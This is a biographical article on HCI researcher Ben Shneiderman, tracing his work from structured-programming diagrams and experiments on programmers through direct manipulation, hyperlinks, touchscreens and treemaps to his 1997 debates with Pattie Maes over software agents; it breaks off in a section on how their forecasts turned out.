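# Ben Shneiderman: from human-computer interaction research at Maryland to human-centered AI

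## Education and the psychology of programming, 1964 to 1982

Ben Shneiderman (born 1947) is an American computer scientist at the University of Maryland and one of the founders of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to make computers easier to use well. Since about 2019 he has argued that engineers should build AI as tools under human control and stop trying to replace people with it. He came to that position after four decades of designing interfaces and testing them on users, and his approach to it dates from before HCI had a name.

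### From physics to computer science

Most of the record of those years comes from Shneiderman's own recollections. The fullest account is Alan Macfarlane's *Ben Shneiderman* (2011), an interview he filmed in Cambridge in 2009. Shneiderman, the son of two journalists, entered City College of New York in 1964 to study physics. He did well in mathematics but struggled in physics once the courses moved from pendulums to quantum theory. In the summer of 1966 he took over the programming for three of the college's particle physicists. They had about 300,000 photographs from a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. His programs had to work out each particle's path in three dimensions from the curve of its track in a magnetic field. More than forty years later, he recalled that the code first worked on August 8, 1966.

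The physicists needed two years to process their photographs and publish a result, which other physicists then disputed. Shneiderman's Fortran program, on punched cards, either ran or did not, and either way the cause was his own work. He told Macfarlane that this gave him "a great sense of mastery," which is close to what he later wanted interfaces to give their users. But he told the story long after he had published that theory, so his account may fit the theory better than the experience did.

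Shneiderman graduated in 1968 and planned to go into AI. He most wanted to attend graduate school at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were writing some of the earliest AI programs. He visited, paid a deposit and had a fellowship, but this was the middle of the Vietnam War, and his draft board would not defer his military service for graduate study. Carnegie Mellon then offered him a teaching post, which the board also rejected as grounds for deferment. The board did accept a job at the two-year college in Farmingdale, on Long Island, where he spent three years teaching Fortran and data processing for fifteen hours a week to students who wanted jobs in the field.

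Shneiderman began taking classes at the nearby State University of New York at Stony Brook. One of his teachers was Herbert Gelernter, an AI pioneer who worked on programs that prove geometry theorems. Shneiderman offered to write his own theorem prover in place of the midterm exam, but Gelernter refused. Shneiderman wrote his doctoral dissertation on databases under Jack Heller, who was building computer catalogs for museums. It used graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines that connect them, to describe how a computer can store linked records, with the Museum of Modern Art's catalog as the practical case. He received the degree in 1973, and by his account it was Stony Brook's first PhD in computer science.

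### The Nassi–Shneiderman diagram

His best-known work as a student grew out of a dispute over the GOTO statement, an instruction that sends the computer to another line of the program. A program full of such jumps is hard to follow because a reader can't tell from a given line how the computer got there. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed abolishing unrestricted jumps in 1968. The alternative, structured programming, builds every program from steps in sequence, choices (if this, do that, else do something else) and loops.

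Programmers of the time planned their code with flowcharts, in which arrows join one box to another. An arrow can lead anywhere, so the flowchart has the same weakness as the GOTO. Shneiderman recalls that he thought of a replacement in about fifteen minutes, while the British software engineer Michael Jackson was lecturing in New York on structured programming. He took the sketch to Isaac Nassi, a fellow student whose dissertation dealt with the subject. Nassi and Shneiderman (1973), in *Flowchart Techniques for Structured Programming*, did away with the arrows and put boxes inside boxes. A program that goes through a list of readings, adds up the positive ones and counts the rest would look roughly like this:

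```
+--------------------------------------------------+
| set the total and the count of rejects to zero   |
+--------------------------------------------------+
| for each reading in the list                     |
|    +---------------------------------------------+
|    |\        is the reading above zero?         /|
|    | yes      \                       /      no  |
|    +----------------------+----------------------+
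|    | add it to the total  | add 1 to the rejects |
+----+----------------------+----------------------+
| print the total and the count                    |
+--------------------------------------------------+
```

The reader starts at the top and leaves at the bottom. The L-shaped box is the loop, and the strip down its left side shows which steps the computer repeats. The choice is inside the loop, with one column for each answer. Any plain box can hold another complete diagram, so the nesting can go as deep as the problem needs.

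The notation has no symbol for a jump from the middle of the loop to some distant line. A box can only lie inside another box, or above, below or beside it. This does not limit what programs can compute, since Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini had proved in 1966 that any flowchart program has an equivalent without arbitrary jumps. But their mechanical conversion produced obscure code, cluttered with extra true-or-false variables, which was a reason to plan a program without jumps from the start. Nassi and Shneiderman allowed limited exits, such as a statement that breaks out of the loop around it. They conceded that their method might require more forethought, but they expected it to make debugging and maintenance easier, and they wrote that the notation "forces" the programmer to think in an orderly way. They supported these claims with worked examples but did not test them.

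*Communications of the ACM*, the main journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rejected the paper on October 4, 1972. In a report reproduced in a forum post by DonHopkins, the referee advised the two students to "collect all copies of this technical report and burn them." The referee argued that flowcharts were a crutch for people trying to read confusing programs, and that well-structured programs didn't need them. If a structured flowchart translated so easily into code, the programmer might as well "erase those silly boxes." The paper came out in August 1973 in *SIGPLAN Notices*, an unrefereed ACM newsletter. Other people soon wrote software for drawing the diagrams, and Germany made them a national standard in 1985.

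### Testing flowcharts on programmers

The diagram was advice about how to program, as was *The Elements of FORTRAN Style* (1972), which Shneiderman had already written with his friend Charles Kreitzberg. The book contained rules for variable names, comments, indentation and dividing programs into modules. These rules were conjectures based on experience. In an interview, ACM Computers & Society's *Making A Difference Award (2001)*, he says that writing them led him to ask whether they were legitimate, and so to run controlled experiments.

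Shneiderman learned to run experiments on programmers at Indiana University, where he became an assistant professor in 1973. Richard Mayer, a young psychologist there, taught him experimental method and learned about computing in exchange. In the basic design, researchers wrote two versions of a program that differed in one feature, gave them to two groups of programmers, and measured how well each group understood or repaired its version. In *Experimental testing in programming languages, stylistic considerations and design techniques* (1975), Shneiderman asked the whole field to settle its disputes this way. "Personal testimonials do not suffice," he wrote. He also noted that his own new flowchart technique was gaining acceptance but that nobody had yet validated it by experiment.

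*Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming* (Shneiderman, Mayer and colleagues, 1977) reports five experiments on whether ordinary flowcharts help people write, understand, debug and modify programs. The participants were undergraduates who programmed in Fortran. The charts had about one box per program statement, which made them longer than the programs, and students working from existing code also had the program text. For understanding and debugging, the researchers compared students who had a detailed chart, a coarser one or none. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups with flowcharts and the groups without. They had picked problems and conditions that should have favored the charts, but in some cases the students without them had the higher average.

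The overall result combines opposite results from two universities. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) report in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* that Indiana students, whose courses had not stressed flowcharts, did worse with them than without, while Purdue students, whose courses had stressed them, did better. These results are consistent with flowcharts helping people who have learned to read them and hindering everyone else, so the experiments do not prove flowcharts useless. All of the participants were students working on fairly short programs.

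Other experiments from the same years suggested why the charts did so little. In one, 79 people, from complete beginners to professionals, tried to memorize two Fortran programs of about 20 lines, one in working order and one shuffled. The beginners did about equally badly on both. The professionals did badly on the shuffled program but very well on the working one. Their written versions often used different variable names or put the statements in a different order, but did the same job. They had remembered what the program did and rebuilt the text from that.

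Shneiderman and Mayer made this into a model of how programmers think. Syntactic knowledge is the arbitrary detail of a particular language, such as where the semicolons go, which people learn by rote and forget easily. Semantic knowledge is an understanding of what a loop or a sorting method does, and it carries over from one language to another. In the model, programmers understand a program by turning its text, group by group, into a semantic structure in their minds. Arbitrary jumps hinder this because the reader can't tell what a group of lines does from those lines alone. A detailed flowchart may help the reader turn text into meaning, as the Purdue results suggested, or it may get in the way by repeating the text in another notation, as the Indiana results suggested. Something of the Carnegie Mellon plan survived in the model, which draws on the psychology of information processing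 that Newell and Simon had done much to create.

The anonymous referee of 1972 had been partly right on this point. In his own experiments, Shneiderman also found that a diagram that restates the code line by line helps little. But he had tested conventional flowcharts, which left open whether the nested boxes would do better.

*Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* (Shneiderman, 1982) reports a follow-up on what sort of picture would help programmers. In November 1979, 57 students answered 15 questions about a 223-line program. All of them had the program and a list of its commands. A third also got an outline of its steps in near-English, and another third got a diagram of the four tables in which it kept its data. The outline made no significant difference, but the diagram did, and the students who had it scored higher on average on every question, even those about procedure.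 A second experiment compared words with pictures and found that the format did not matter. Information about the data helped more in either form. An aid was useful if it gave programmers information they could not easily get from the code.

Later studies by others disagreed. *Flowcharts versus program design languages* (1983) reported an experiment in which designers produced better and more detailed designs in a structured near-English notation than with flowcharts. David Scanlan came to the opposite view in 1989. According to a summary on the blog Modeling Languages, people in his experiment understood algorithms faster from structured flowcharts than from near-English outlines, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the algorithm. Scanlan thought that flaws in earlier studies might have hidden this benefit. His result and Shneiderman's can both be true, because Scanlan compared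 flowcharts with outlines, while Shneiderman's students had the actual program.

### *Software Psychology* and the Gaithersburg conference

In 1976 Shneiderman moved to the University of Maryland, where Edgar Sibley, a senior figure in database research, headed a small Department of Information Systems Management. Sibley was interested in the experiments on programmers. The department belonged to the school of behavioral and social sciences and was close to the psychologists, which suited Shneiderman. When the university later dissolved the department, he moved to computer science, where he says he was "not especially welcome."

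By then he had put the experiments into a book, *Software Psychology: Human Factors in Computer and Information Systems* (1980). Rugaber and Tisdale, in *Software Psychology Requirements for Software Maintenance Activities*, quote its definition of the subject, "a study of human performance in using computer and information systems," and its goal, "to facilitate the human use of computers." Shneiderman applied the methods of several branches of psychology to that goal, from laboratory experiments to the study of personality and of language. He argued that designers should judge a programming language or tool by measuring how quickly people learn it, how many errors they make and how satisfied they are, rather than by machine efficiency, which had been the usual standard.

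Experiments did not always support the rules of good style, including Shneiderman's own. Most programmers indent their code to show its structure, and *The Elements of FORTRAN Style* had recommended it. Yet the studies that Rugaber and Tisdale cite from the book found no benefit in short programs, and Shneiderman and his student Don McKay found that deep indentation made long ones harder to read, because lines ran into the margin and split. Results were mixed for comments, the notes that programmers write in code for human readers. In one of Shneiderman's experiments, two groups of 30 students modified the same 26-line program. One group's version opened with a five-line comment on the program's overall purpose, and the other's had comments throughout that explained every line or two. The students with the single opening comment did better at modifying the program and at recalling it afterward.

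Experiments on modular programs also gave mixed results. In a class of 30, students scored 89.5 out of 100 on a program divided into meaningful modules, 77.3 on an undivided one and 67.9 on one divided at random, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In another class of 39, who had little practice with subroutines, students scored lowest on average with the meaningful modules. Shneiderman and Mayer attributed the reversal to training, a plausible explanation, but one they reached after seeing the scores.

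Shneiderman said many people thought the book was a very strange idea. Both computer science book clubs then made it a selection. Around the same time, he was organizing the Software Psychology Society, which advertised "no members, no officers, no dues" and drew forty to sixty people a month to talks at George Washington University in Washington, DC. In 1982, some of the people involved held a conference on human factors in computing systems in nearby Gaithersburg, Maryland. The University of Maryland's *About Ben Shneiderman* credits the idea to him and Bill Curtis, another psychologist of programming. Shneiderman told ACM Computers & Society that the organizers had hoped for 200 or 300 people and 906 came.

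Personal computers contributed a good deal to that number. Shneiderman's experiments had studied programmers, but by 1982 people with no programming training were buying their own computers, and manufacturers had a commercial reason to care whether these customers could use their machines. Shneiderman recalls that the ACM's Special Interest Group on Computer-Human Interaction (SIGCHI) was formed the following year and took over the conference, which became the field's main annual meeting and has drawn as many as 3,000 people.

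## The Human-Computer Interaction Lab, its inventions and the textbook

Shneiderman got his own laboratory in 1983. His experiments on programmers had caught the attention of Azriel Rosenfeld, a Maryland professor who was setting up a Center for Automation Research. As Robinson (2023) recounts in *Game Changers*, Rosenfeld wanted him to start a group inside the center. Shneiderman directed this group, the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, until 2000. It struggled for acceptance at first because few people in computing saw the value of psychological studies of users. According to the University of Maryland's *History* of the lab, it was founded because personal computers and office machines were bringing in new kinds of users, and someone needed to study the machines' design and their effects on jobs and society.

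The lab combined computer science with psychology and library and information studies, and the university's College of Information Studies later became one of its two parent bodies. Catherine Plaisant joined as a research scientist in 1987, worked with Shneiderman for more than thirty years and wrote over a hundred papers with him. The lab's method grew out of the experiments on programmers. Its members built several versions of an interface, gave them to users, and measured speed, errors and satisfaction. Shneiderman also wanted each project to have a real customer. He told Macfarlane that even his undergraduates had to build systems for somebody outside the classroom, and that he had no time to waste on abstract problems.

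### Direct manipulation

Many of the lab's designs apply one theory, which Shneiderman had sketched in a 1981 abstract titled *Direct manipulation* and set out in full in August 1983 in *Computer*, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Most people at the time put up with their computer systems or hated them, but a few systems had users who loved them and showed them off. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation* (1983), reported that he had talked to these enthusiasts and looked for what their systems had in common. He called the common style direct manipulation, and it has three main principles:

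1. The object that the user is working on stays visible all the time.
2. The user acts on it physically, by pointing, dragging or pressing a labeled button, and does not have to type commands in a special syntax.
3. Each action is fast, small and reversible, and its effect on the object shows immediately.

The 1983 list had a fourth principle, that beginners should be able to start with a few commands and learn the rest in layers. Shneiderman had dropped it by 1997, when he published *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*.

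His favorite example was driving. A driver who wants to go left turns the wheel left, sees the view change and corrects the turn. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, and then typing a second command to find out where the car was. Much office software worked like that in 1983. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, worked more like steering a car. When a user changed one figure in a household budget, every total that depended on it updated on the screen at once.

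He explained the appeal with the model he and Mayer had built for programmers, in which syntax is the part people easily forget. If the document is on the screen and users can move a sentence by pointing at it, they have little syntax to learn and can think about the document. Reversibility also matters, because people are less anxious about trying a step they know they can undo.

Shneiderman named a style of interface that designers were already using and gave an account of why it worked. His article cited the Xerox Star, an office computer whose users printed a document by dragging its icon onto a picture of a printer, and Apple's newly announced Lisa. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1986), credit him with the term "direct manipulation".

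Much of Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation in the article rested on users' enthusiasm, although he had told his field in 1975 that testimonials were not enough. He did cite one study in which people using full-screen editors took half as long as people using editors that showed one line at a time, and he called for more measurement.

He also acknowledged problems with the approach. His own flowchart experiments had shown that pictures do not always help. Users have to learn what an icon means, which can take as long as learning a word, and they may draw wrong conclusions from it. Icons also take up space, and an experienced user would rather see 50 document names than 10 pictures with shortened labels. He accepted that the approach might not suit some complex applications.

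Shneiderman's claim that direct manipulation systems rarely need error messages, because users see a mistake at once and reverse it, did badly in practice. In *A Layered Interaction Analysis of Direct Manipulation*, Jakob Nielsen replied that errors are frequent in such systems and that the messages are often poor, perhaps because designers had believed Shneiderman's claim. Nielsen had often watched Macintosh users, including one with a year's experience, get stuck on the message "An Application could not be found for this Document." The document's icon did not help them, because the cause of the problem was not on the screen.

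### The highlighted link

The lab's best-known application of the theory is the link that a reader follows by selecting a phrase in the text. It came out of an electronic encyclopedia begun in 1983 and later named Hyperties. An early version showed photographs from a videodisc next to a text screen with a caption and a numbered menu of further articles. On one screen the caption named several Polish poets, and the menu below repeated almost the same names. Shneiderman recalls asking the programmer, his student Dan Ostroff, whether readers could select the names in the caption instead. In an interview with HIBAR Research (2018), he credits Ostroff with implementing the link and another student, Larry Koved, with working on the key paper, published in 1986. They called the links "embedded menus."

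The lab then ran about 20 studies of details such as article length, the "back" button and the color of links, according to the University of Maryland's history of Hyperties. Red links were easier to spot, but Shneiderman says readers understood and remembered less of the text, so the lab chose light blue. His students never published their highlighting experiments, so there is no way to check the size of the effect. Cognetics, a company where his old co-author Charles Kreitzberg worked, sold Hyperties commercially, and Hewlett-Packard used it to distribute a printer's documentation in 15 languages. The ACM also used it for *Hypertext on Hypertext*, an electronic edition of the July 1988 issue of its *Communications*, and sold more than 4,000 copies.

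The following March, Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the physics laboratory CERN, wrote the proposal that led to the World Wide Web. The University of Maryland states that he cited the ACM disk as the source of the idea of links and adopted the lab's light blue. The proposal supports much less. Berners-Lee (1989) wrote in *Information Management* that "several programs" had explored these ideas and that most used "hot spots" such as icons or highlighted phrases. He did not name Hyperties or Shneiderman, or discuss the color of links. He listed the ACM disk in his references but did not cite it in the passage on hot spots. The ACM had also published the disk in three versions, each made with a different program, so the reference does not show that he had used Hyperties.

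The dispute over credit came up again in April 2020 on a mailing list about the history of the internet. Jeff Rulifson objected to an article that credited Shneiderman with inventing hyperlinks in 1988. In his message, *origins of the term "hyperlink"*, Rulifson pointed out that he had implemented links twenty years earlier. Vint Cerf noted in the same discussion (2020) that Rulifson had been the principal programmer of NLS, the system in which Douglas Engelbart introduced such links in the 1960s.

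Shneiderman replied in an email that Gilmore (2020) forwarded to the list. He granted that Engelbart had shown a list of clickable items in 1968, and he claimed credit only for the highlighted, selectable phrase inside a paragraph, not for the word "hyperlink." He added that Berners-Lee had told him at the time that the Hyperties disk was an influence.

This narrower claim is much easier to defend. The lab was using such links by the mid-1980s and published studies of them in 1986, three years before the proposal. How much the lab influenced the web is less certain, because Berners-Lee described hot spots as a common feature of such programs, and the evidence for direct influence is Shneiderman's report of a conversation.

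### Selecting by lifting the finger

Hyperties was meant for places such as museums, where a mouse was impractical, so the lab turned to touchscreens, which had a bad reputation. According to Plaisant's history of the lab's touchscreen work, most books on interfaces stated that a target had to be larger than a fingertip, but Hyperties readers had to pick single letters from an index. Touchscreens usually acted as soon as a finger landed, so if it was slightly off target, the computer carried out the wrong command before the user could correct the position.

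The lab's remedy follows from the third principle of direct manipulation. When the user touches the screen, a cursor appears about half an inch above the finger, and the item under the cursor lights up. The computer acts only when the finger leaves the screen, so the user can first slide to the right item without having to undo anything.

In *Improving the Accuracy of Touch Screens* (1988), Potter, Weldon and Shneiderman compared this technique, which they called take-off, with two others. Twenty-four volunteers, most of them computer science students, had to find and touch the two-letter abbreviations of US states in a dense grid of 50. Each person used all three techniques, in varying order, completing 5 practice trials and 15 recorded trials with each.

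| Technique | When the computer selects an item | Average errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-on | At the first touch, if the finger hits an item | 5.08 | 17.73 s |
| First-contact | When the sliding finger first reaches any item | 4.08 | 16.93 s |
| Take-off | When the finger leaves the screen | 2.25 | 20.92 s |

Each time appears to cover five selections. Users made less than half as many errors with take-off as with land-on, and they were more satisfied with it. Take-off was significantly slower than first-contact, but its difference in speed from land-on could have been due to chance. The researchers hoped practice would narrow the time gap.

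The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from waiting for the finger to lift, because only the take-off version had the raised cursor, the highlighting and software that kept the cursor from jittering. The idea wasn't wholly new either, since Potter and colleagues mentioned other attempts at a take-off technique. An earlier experiment by someone else, with targets three-quarters of an inch square, had found no significant difference between similar versions of take-off and first-contact. The benefit may depend on small, crowded targets like those Hyperties needed.

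The lab kept refining the design. *High precision touchscreens* (1991), by Sears and Shneiderman, found that with better stabilizing software, people could select a single pixel, about half a millimeter across. Experienced users reached 20 words a minute on a touchscreen keyboard three inches wide. Plaisant notes that the iPhone, released in 2007, also selects on lift-off. Lawyers contesting Apple's "slide to unlock" patents later cited a sliding switch the lab had designed in 1990 to control household devices.

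### Sliders and treemaps

From about 1991 Shneiderman worked mainly on information visualization, the use of interactive pictures of data to help people find patterns. Part of this work replaced typed database queries with sliders, an approach he called dynamic queries. In the lab's FilmFinder, each film was a colored mark on a chart, placed by year and popularity. A user who wanted a short film moved the slider for length, and the marks for longer films disappeared. Users didn't have to guess the right query in advance, because every small movement showed its result and they could move the slider back. He reported that people found information faster with dynamic queries than by typing questions in ordinary English, though the comparison was with the language software of the early 1990s.

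Christopher Ahlberg, a visiting student who worked on these systems, turned them into a company, Spotfire. Shneiderman recalled that it was founded in 1997, but the university lists him as a board member from 1996. Drug researchers became important customers, and the company grew to about 200 employees before the software firm TIBCO bought it in 2007. In 1996 Shneiderman condensed the approach behind the systems into advice that students of visualization still learn: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand."

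Shneiderman invented the treemap to find out who was using the space on a full disk. It was the 80-megabyte drive of a Macintosh that fourteen people in the lab shared. He wanted one picture of the whole disk in which every user, folder and file had an area proportional to its size, with no screen space wasted. He recalls drawing failed versions for months before he thought of the solution in the faculty lounge. The procedure took six lines of code, and he needed three days to convince himself that it was right.

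A treemap cuts the screen in alternate directions. If three users fill the disk with 40, 24 and 16 MB, the program cuts the screen into vertical strips that take up 50, 30 and 20% of its width, matching each user's share of the total. It then cuts the first strip horizontally. If that user has one folder of 30 MB and another of 10 MB, the folders get 75 and 25% of the strip's height.

```
+--------------------+------------+--------+
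|                    |            |        |
|                    |            |        |
|   User A           |  User B    | User C |
|   folder 1         |            |        |
|   30 MB            |  24 MB     | 16 MB  |
|                    |            |        |
+--------------------+            |        |
|   folder 2, 10 MB  |            |        |
|                    |            |        |
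+--------------------+------------+--------+
```

The larger folder now covers 75% of 50%, or 37.5% of the screen, which is also its share of the disk (30 of 80 MB). The program would cut that folder's area vertically again, and so on down to single files. The code is short because the same procedure calls itself at each level, changing only the direction of the cut.

The areas are always right, but the shapes can be awkward. A user with 1 MB on this disk would get a strip the full height of the screen and 1.25% of its width. On a 640 by 480 pixel display, that is 8 pixels wide and 480 tall. People find it hard to compare such a strip with a square of the same area. Later algorithms produce squarer rectangles but may lose the original order of the items. Treemaps came to be used for much more than disks, notably in the financial site SmartMoney's map of the stock market. Shneiderman also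 made a series of treemap prints as art, and one set is in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art. His dissertation had used the museum's catalog as its practical case.

### The textbook and its rules

Shneiderman's textbook, *Designing the User Interface*, brought together what he and others had learned about design. He told Macfarlane that the first edition came out in 1986, and his faculty profile gives the same year, but the 1988 touchscreen paper lists it as a 1987 book. Plaisant became a co-author with the fourth edition in 2005, and the sixth appeared in 2016 with further authors. Shneiderman said the early book dealt with fairly small groups of users, such as programmers and medical specialists, while the fifth edition had to cover four billion cell phone users.

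Its best-known part is a list called the Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design. The wording has changed between editions, but in substance they are:

1. Be consistent in terms, layout and sequences of actions.
2. Provide for different users, with shortcuts for experts and explanations for beginners.
3. Give informative feedback for every action.
4. Organize actions into sequences with a clear end, so that users know when they have finished.
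5. Prevent errors where possible, and make the rest easy to repair.
6. Make actions easy to reverse.
7. Keep users in control.
8. Don't make users carry information in their heads from one screen to the next.

The seventh rule matters most for Shneiderman's later work. Earlier editions phrased it as supporting an "internal locus of control," a psychologist's term for people's sense that they cause what happens to them. Shneiderman explained it using advice from Brian Gaines, an earlier writer on interactive systems, that users should initiate actions rather than respond to them. A program that breaks the rule might interrupt with a question, rearrange a menu overnight or do something the user didn't ask for. Even if the change is an improvement, the user has to work out what happened and can no longer be sure what the next click will do.

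The idea was already in the 1983 article, where Shneiderman wrote that people gain confidence because they start an action, feel in control and can predict the response. He was more tentative about the evidence then than one would expect from the word "rule", and wrote only that users of working software "apparently prefer" to be in charge. In the same article, he objected to programs that congratulate people. Video games kept a running score that players could judge for themselves, whereas a message such as "You're doing great!" might seem annoying and deceptive.

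The rule allows a great deal of automation. In 1997 Shneiderman gave the example of a car's ignition. Turning the key sets off complex calculations in the engine's computer, which adjusts to temperature and air pressure, but the driver starts the process and gets the same result each time. Alarms are a harder case, since a machine that detects a fault must act first. The 1983 article describes a partial solution, a display that Honeywell made for refineries and power plants. It drew a red line when a sensor went out of range, and the operator then decided what to inspect and which valves to reset. This works when the operator has time to decide. By 1997 Shneiderman was also in open dispute over the rule with researchers who wanted software to act for users without a command.

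### Later books, honors and retirement

In his other books, Shneiderman moved from interfaces toward their uses. *Readings in Information Visualization* (1999), with Stuart Card and Jock Mackinlay, collected the field's main papers. *Leonardo's Laptop* (2002), written for general readers, argued that designers should start from what people need to do rather than what machines can do. It won an IEEE award for literary contribution in 2003. He later co-wrote a guide to NodeXL, a program for mapping social networks. In *The New ABCs of Research* (2016), he argued for combining applied and basic research, as his lab had done since the 1980s.

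The ACM made him a fellow in 1997, and its computer-human interaction group, SIGCHI, gave him its lifetime achievement award in 2001. He also became a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2000 or 2001; Maryland's pages list different years. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2010, citing his research, software and "scholarly texts" on HCI and information visualization. In 2012 he became an IEEE fellow and received the IEEE's career award for visualization, and the National Academy of Inventors elected him in 2015. He retired from Maryland in June 2017, at 69, and stopped taking students, but he continued to write and lecture.

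## From the debate on software agents to oversight of algorithms, 1997 to 2019

Shneiderman argued against "intelligent" machines long before he had a name for the alternative he wanted. In January 1993, the magazine *IEEE Software* published an article by him with an introduction by Bill Curtis, his ally from the Gaithersburg conference. Curtis described him as the most forceful opponent in the previous decade of anthropomorphic design, which makes a machine look, speak or behave like a person.

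In that article, *Beyond intelligent machines* (1993), Shneiderman gave four reasons for not calling computers intelligent. The label limits ambition, because a designer trying to build an electronic butler will stop at what a butler can do. A machine that adapts is harder to predict and control. People who think the computer is intelligent will blame it for failures, and he collected newspaper headlines, such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry," that left out whoever had programmed or run the machine. Finally, he held that a computer has no more intelligence than "a wooden pencil," and that people who treat machines as human may end up treating each other as machines.

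His evidence was mostly a list of commercial disappointments, including talking cars, software that answered database questions in English, and robots with five-fingered hands. This is weaker evidence than his flowchart experiments, because a product people want can still fail if engineers can't yet build it well. He returned to the subject in 1995 with *Looking for the bright side of user interface agents*, and two years later he debated a leading advocate of such agents on stage.

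### The debates with Pattie Maes

Pattie Maes directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory and co-founded Firefly, one of the first companies to sell agent software. She and Shneiderman debated in January 1997 at a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and again in March at CHI 97, SIGCHI's annual conference, in Atlanta. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

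Maes defined an interface agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adjusts as those interests change. Her group had built several, including Letizia, which read ahead of a person browsing the web and pointed out links worth following. It might show a scuba diver on an entertainment site that one link led to pages about diving in Florida. Another project, Kasbah, was a marketplace where agents negotiated sales of second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album within two months, asking $12, accepting no less than $9, and staying firm on price until near the deadline. The group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing to offer it to all 15,000 people at MIT.

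Maes began with the overload on computer users. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only what its user had put there, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. By 1997 it also gave access to the web, which was unorganized and constantly changing, and many users couldn't program a video recorder. People with too much to do delegate, she argued, however good the interface is. She would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She was happy to leave the job to a mechanic, though she granted that this meant never learning about cars and giving up control over how the mechanic did the work.

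Shneiderman spent most of his opening demonstrating visualizations. One plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by their age and by how many days officials had taken to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken far longer. The plot also showed odd yellow lines, which the researchers at first took for a bug. They were groups of youths whom police in one county had brought in on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern, but a person could spot one in a tenth of a second. A questioner complained that this was beside the point, since Maes wanted good visualization too, and asked for examples of agents doing harm.

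Shneiderman argued that human-like agents mislead designers, who trust in the machine's supposed cleverness and leave out controls and feedback that users need. He also thought such agents deceive users about what the machine is and make them more anxious about using it. He had already argued in 1993 that they make the machine harder to predict and blur responsibility for what it does. Another of his objections was that users who think "some magical agent" did the job lose the sense of accomplishment.

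Shneiderman again drew his evidence from the market, where talking bank machines and Microsoft's Bob, a program with cartoon helpers, had failed. But Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao (2002) reported in *Anthropomorphic Agents as a UI Paradigm* that experimental research on human-like agents had produced "widely divergent results." They suspected that researchers had paid too little attention to differences between agents and between users.

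The two sides moved closer on several points. Maes had predicted in her written statement for CHI 97 that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, 1997). On stage, she called agents a complement to good interfaces. She said that no agent could guess every film she might want, so she would still need to look some up herself. She agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and to bypass it, and that the most successful agents so far had no face or character. She also limited her own work to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page.

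Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts. He held that the interface had to stay predictable, but that algorithms could adapt unseen at a level "below the table," as they do in his example of a car engine. He also gave the example of saving a file, where the user gets the same file back however the computer stores it. He was willing to put collaborative filtering, which recommends things based on what similar people liked, on this lower level. He praised Firefly's website, where users pointed and clicked and he could not find the word "agents."

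The distinction works better for files than for recommendations. Users know which file should come back and would notice the wrong one. With Firefly, there was no known correct list of films. Users could predict that a click would bring up a list, but they couldn't easily tell whether it was good or whose interests it served.

Maes thought they disagreed because they had studied different people and different problems. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained people who spent a couple of hours a week on the web. These differences explain much of the disagreement. A slider for film length works because every film has a length, but most of the web isn't organized by such consistent attributes. Maes proposed combining the two approaches in a version of FilmFinder with an agent that would highlight films the user might like.

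Her explanation doesn't cover the dispute about responsibility. Maes thought that people should answer for their agents, and she didn't see why agents should differ from other software in this. In Atlanta she suggested that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the debate, and almost all his pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman split the blame between himself, for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat, for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer, for not giving better feedback. Responsibility was hard to assign even for blurred photographs, so holding the user responsible is hardly a complete answer for an agent that buys and sells.

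Henry Lieberman, who had built Letizia, later challenged the premise behind Shneiderman's case. He argued that predictability helps but is not the only source of usability, and that ordinary direct manipulation software was already too complex to be fully predictable. People who insert a picture into Microsoft Word, for example, often can't predict where it will land. Lieberman thought the better standard for such complex programs was whether they behave reasonably, and he expected that software able to learn might even become more predictable. He also warned that short experiments are unfair to agents, which need time to learn their users' habits, and this is a real difficulty for Shneiderman's usual method. Shneiderman has a good answer to the Word example, because the user can see the misplaced picture and undo it, while an agent may act out of the user's sight and do something hard to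 reverse, such as making a sale.

The argument continued for decades. Microsoft Research (2017) lists both Shneiderman and Maes on a CHI 2017 panel called "Human-Computer Integration versus Powerful Tools." They met again at CHI in 2021 to discuss whether AI systems should be "supertools" or collaborators, according to *Designing AI to Work with or for People* by Wang, Maes and colleagues.

### How the forecasts turned out

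Both debaters were guessing about products that hardly existed. The CHI 97 press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), described successful agents as "very rare today."

Shneiderman doubted that speech would ever be "a generally usable tool," except for disabled users and people whose hands or eyes were busy. He argued that speaking uses the short-term memory people also need for solving problems, while using a menu by hand and eye does not interfere. In Shook's *Forbes* interview *Banks that chat and other irrelevancies* (1998), he allowed for dictation and telephone services but did not think speech would ever become widely used, and he offered to bet 1% of his net worth against 1% of Bill Gates's.

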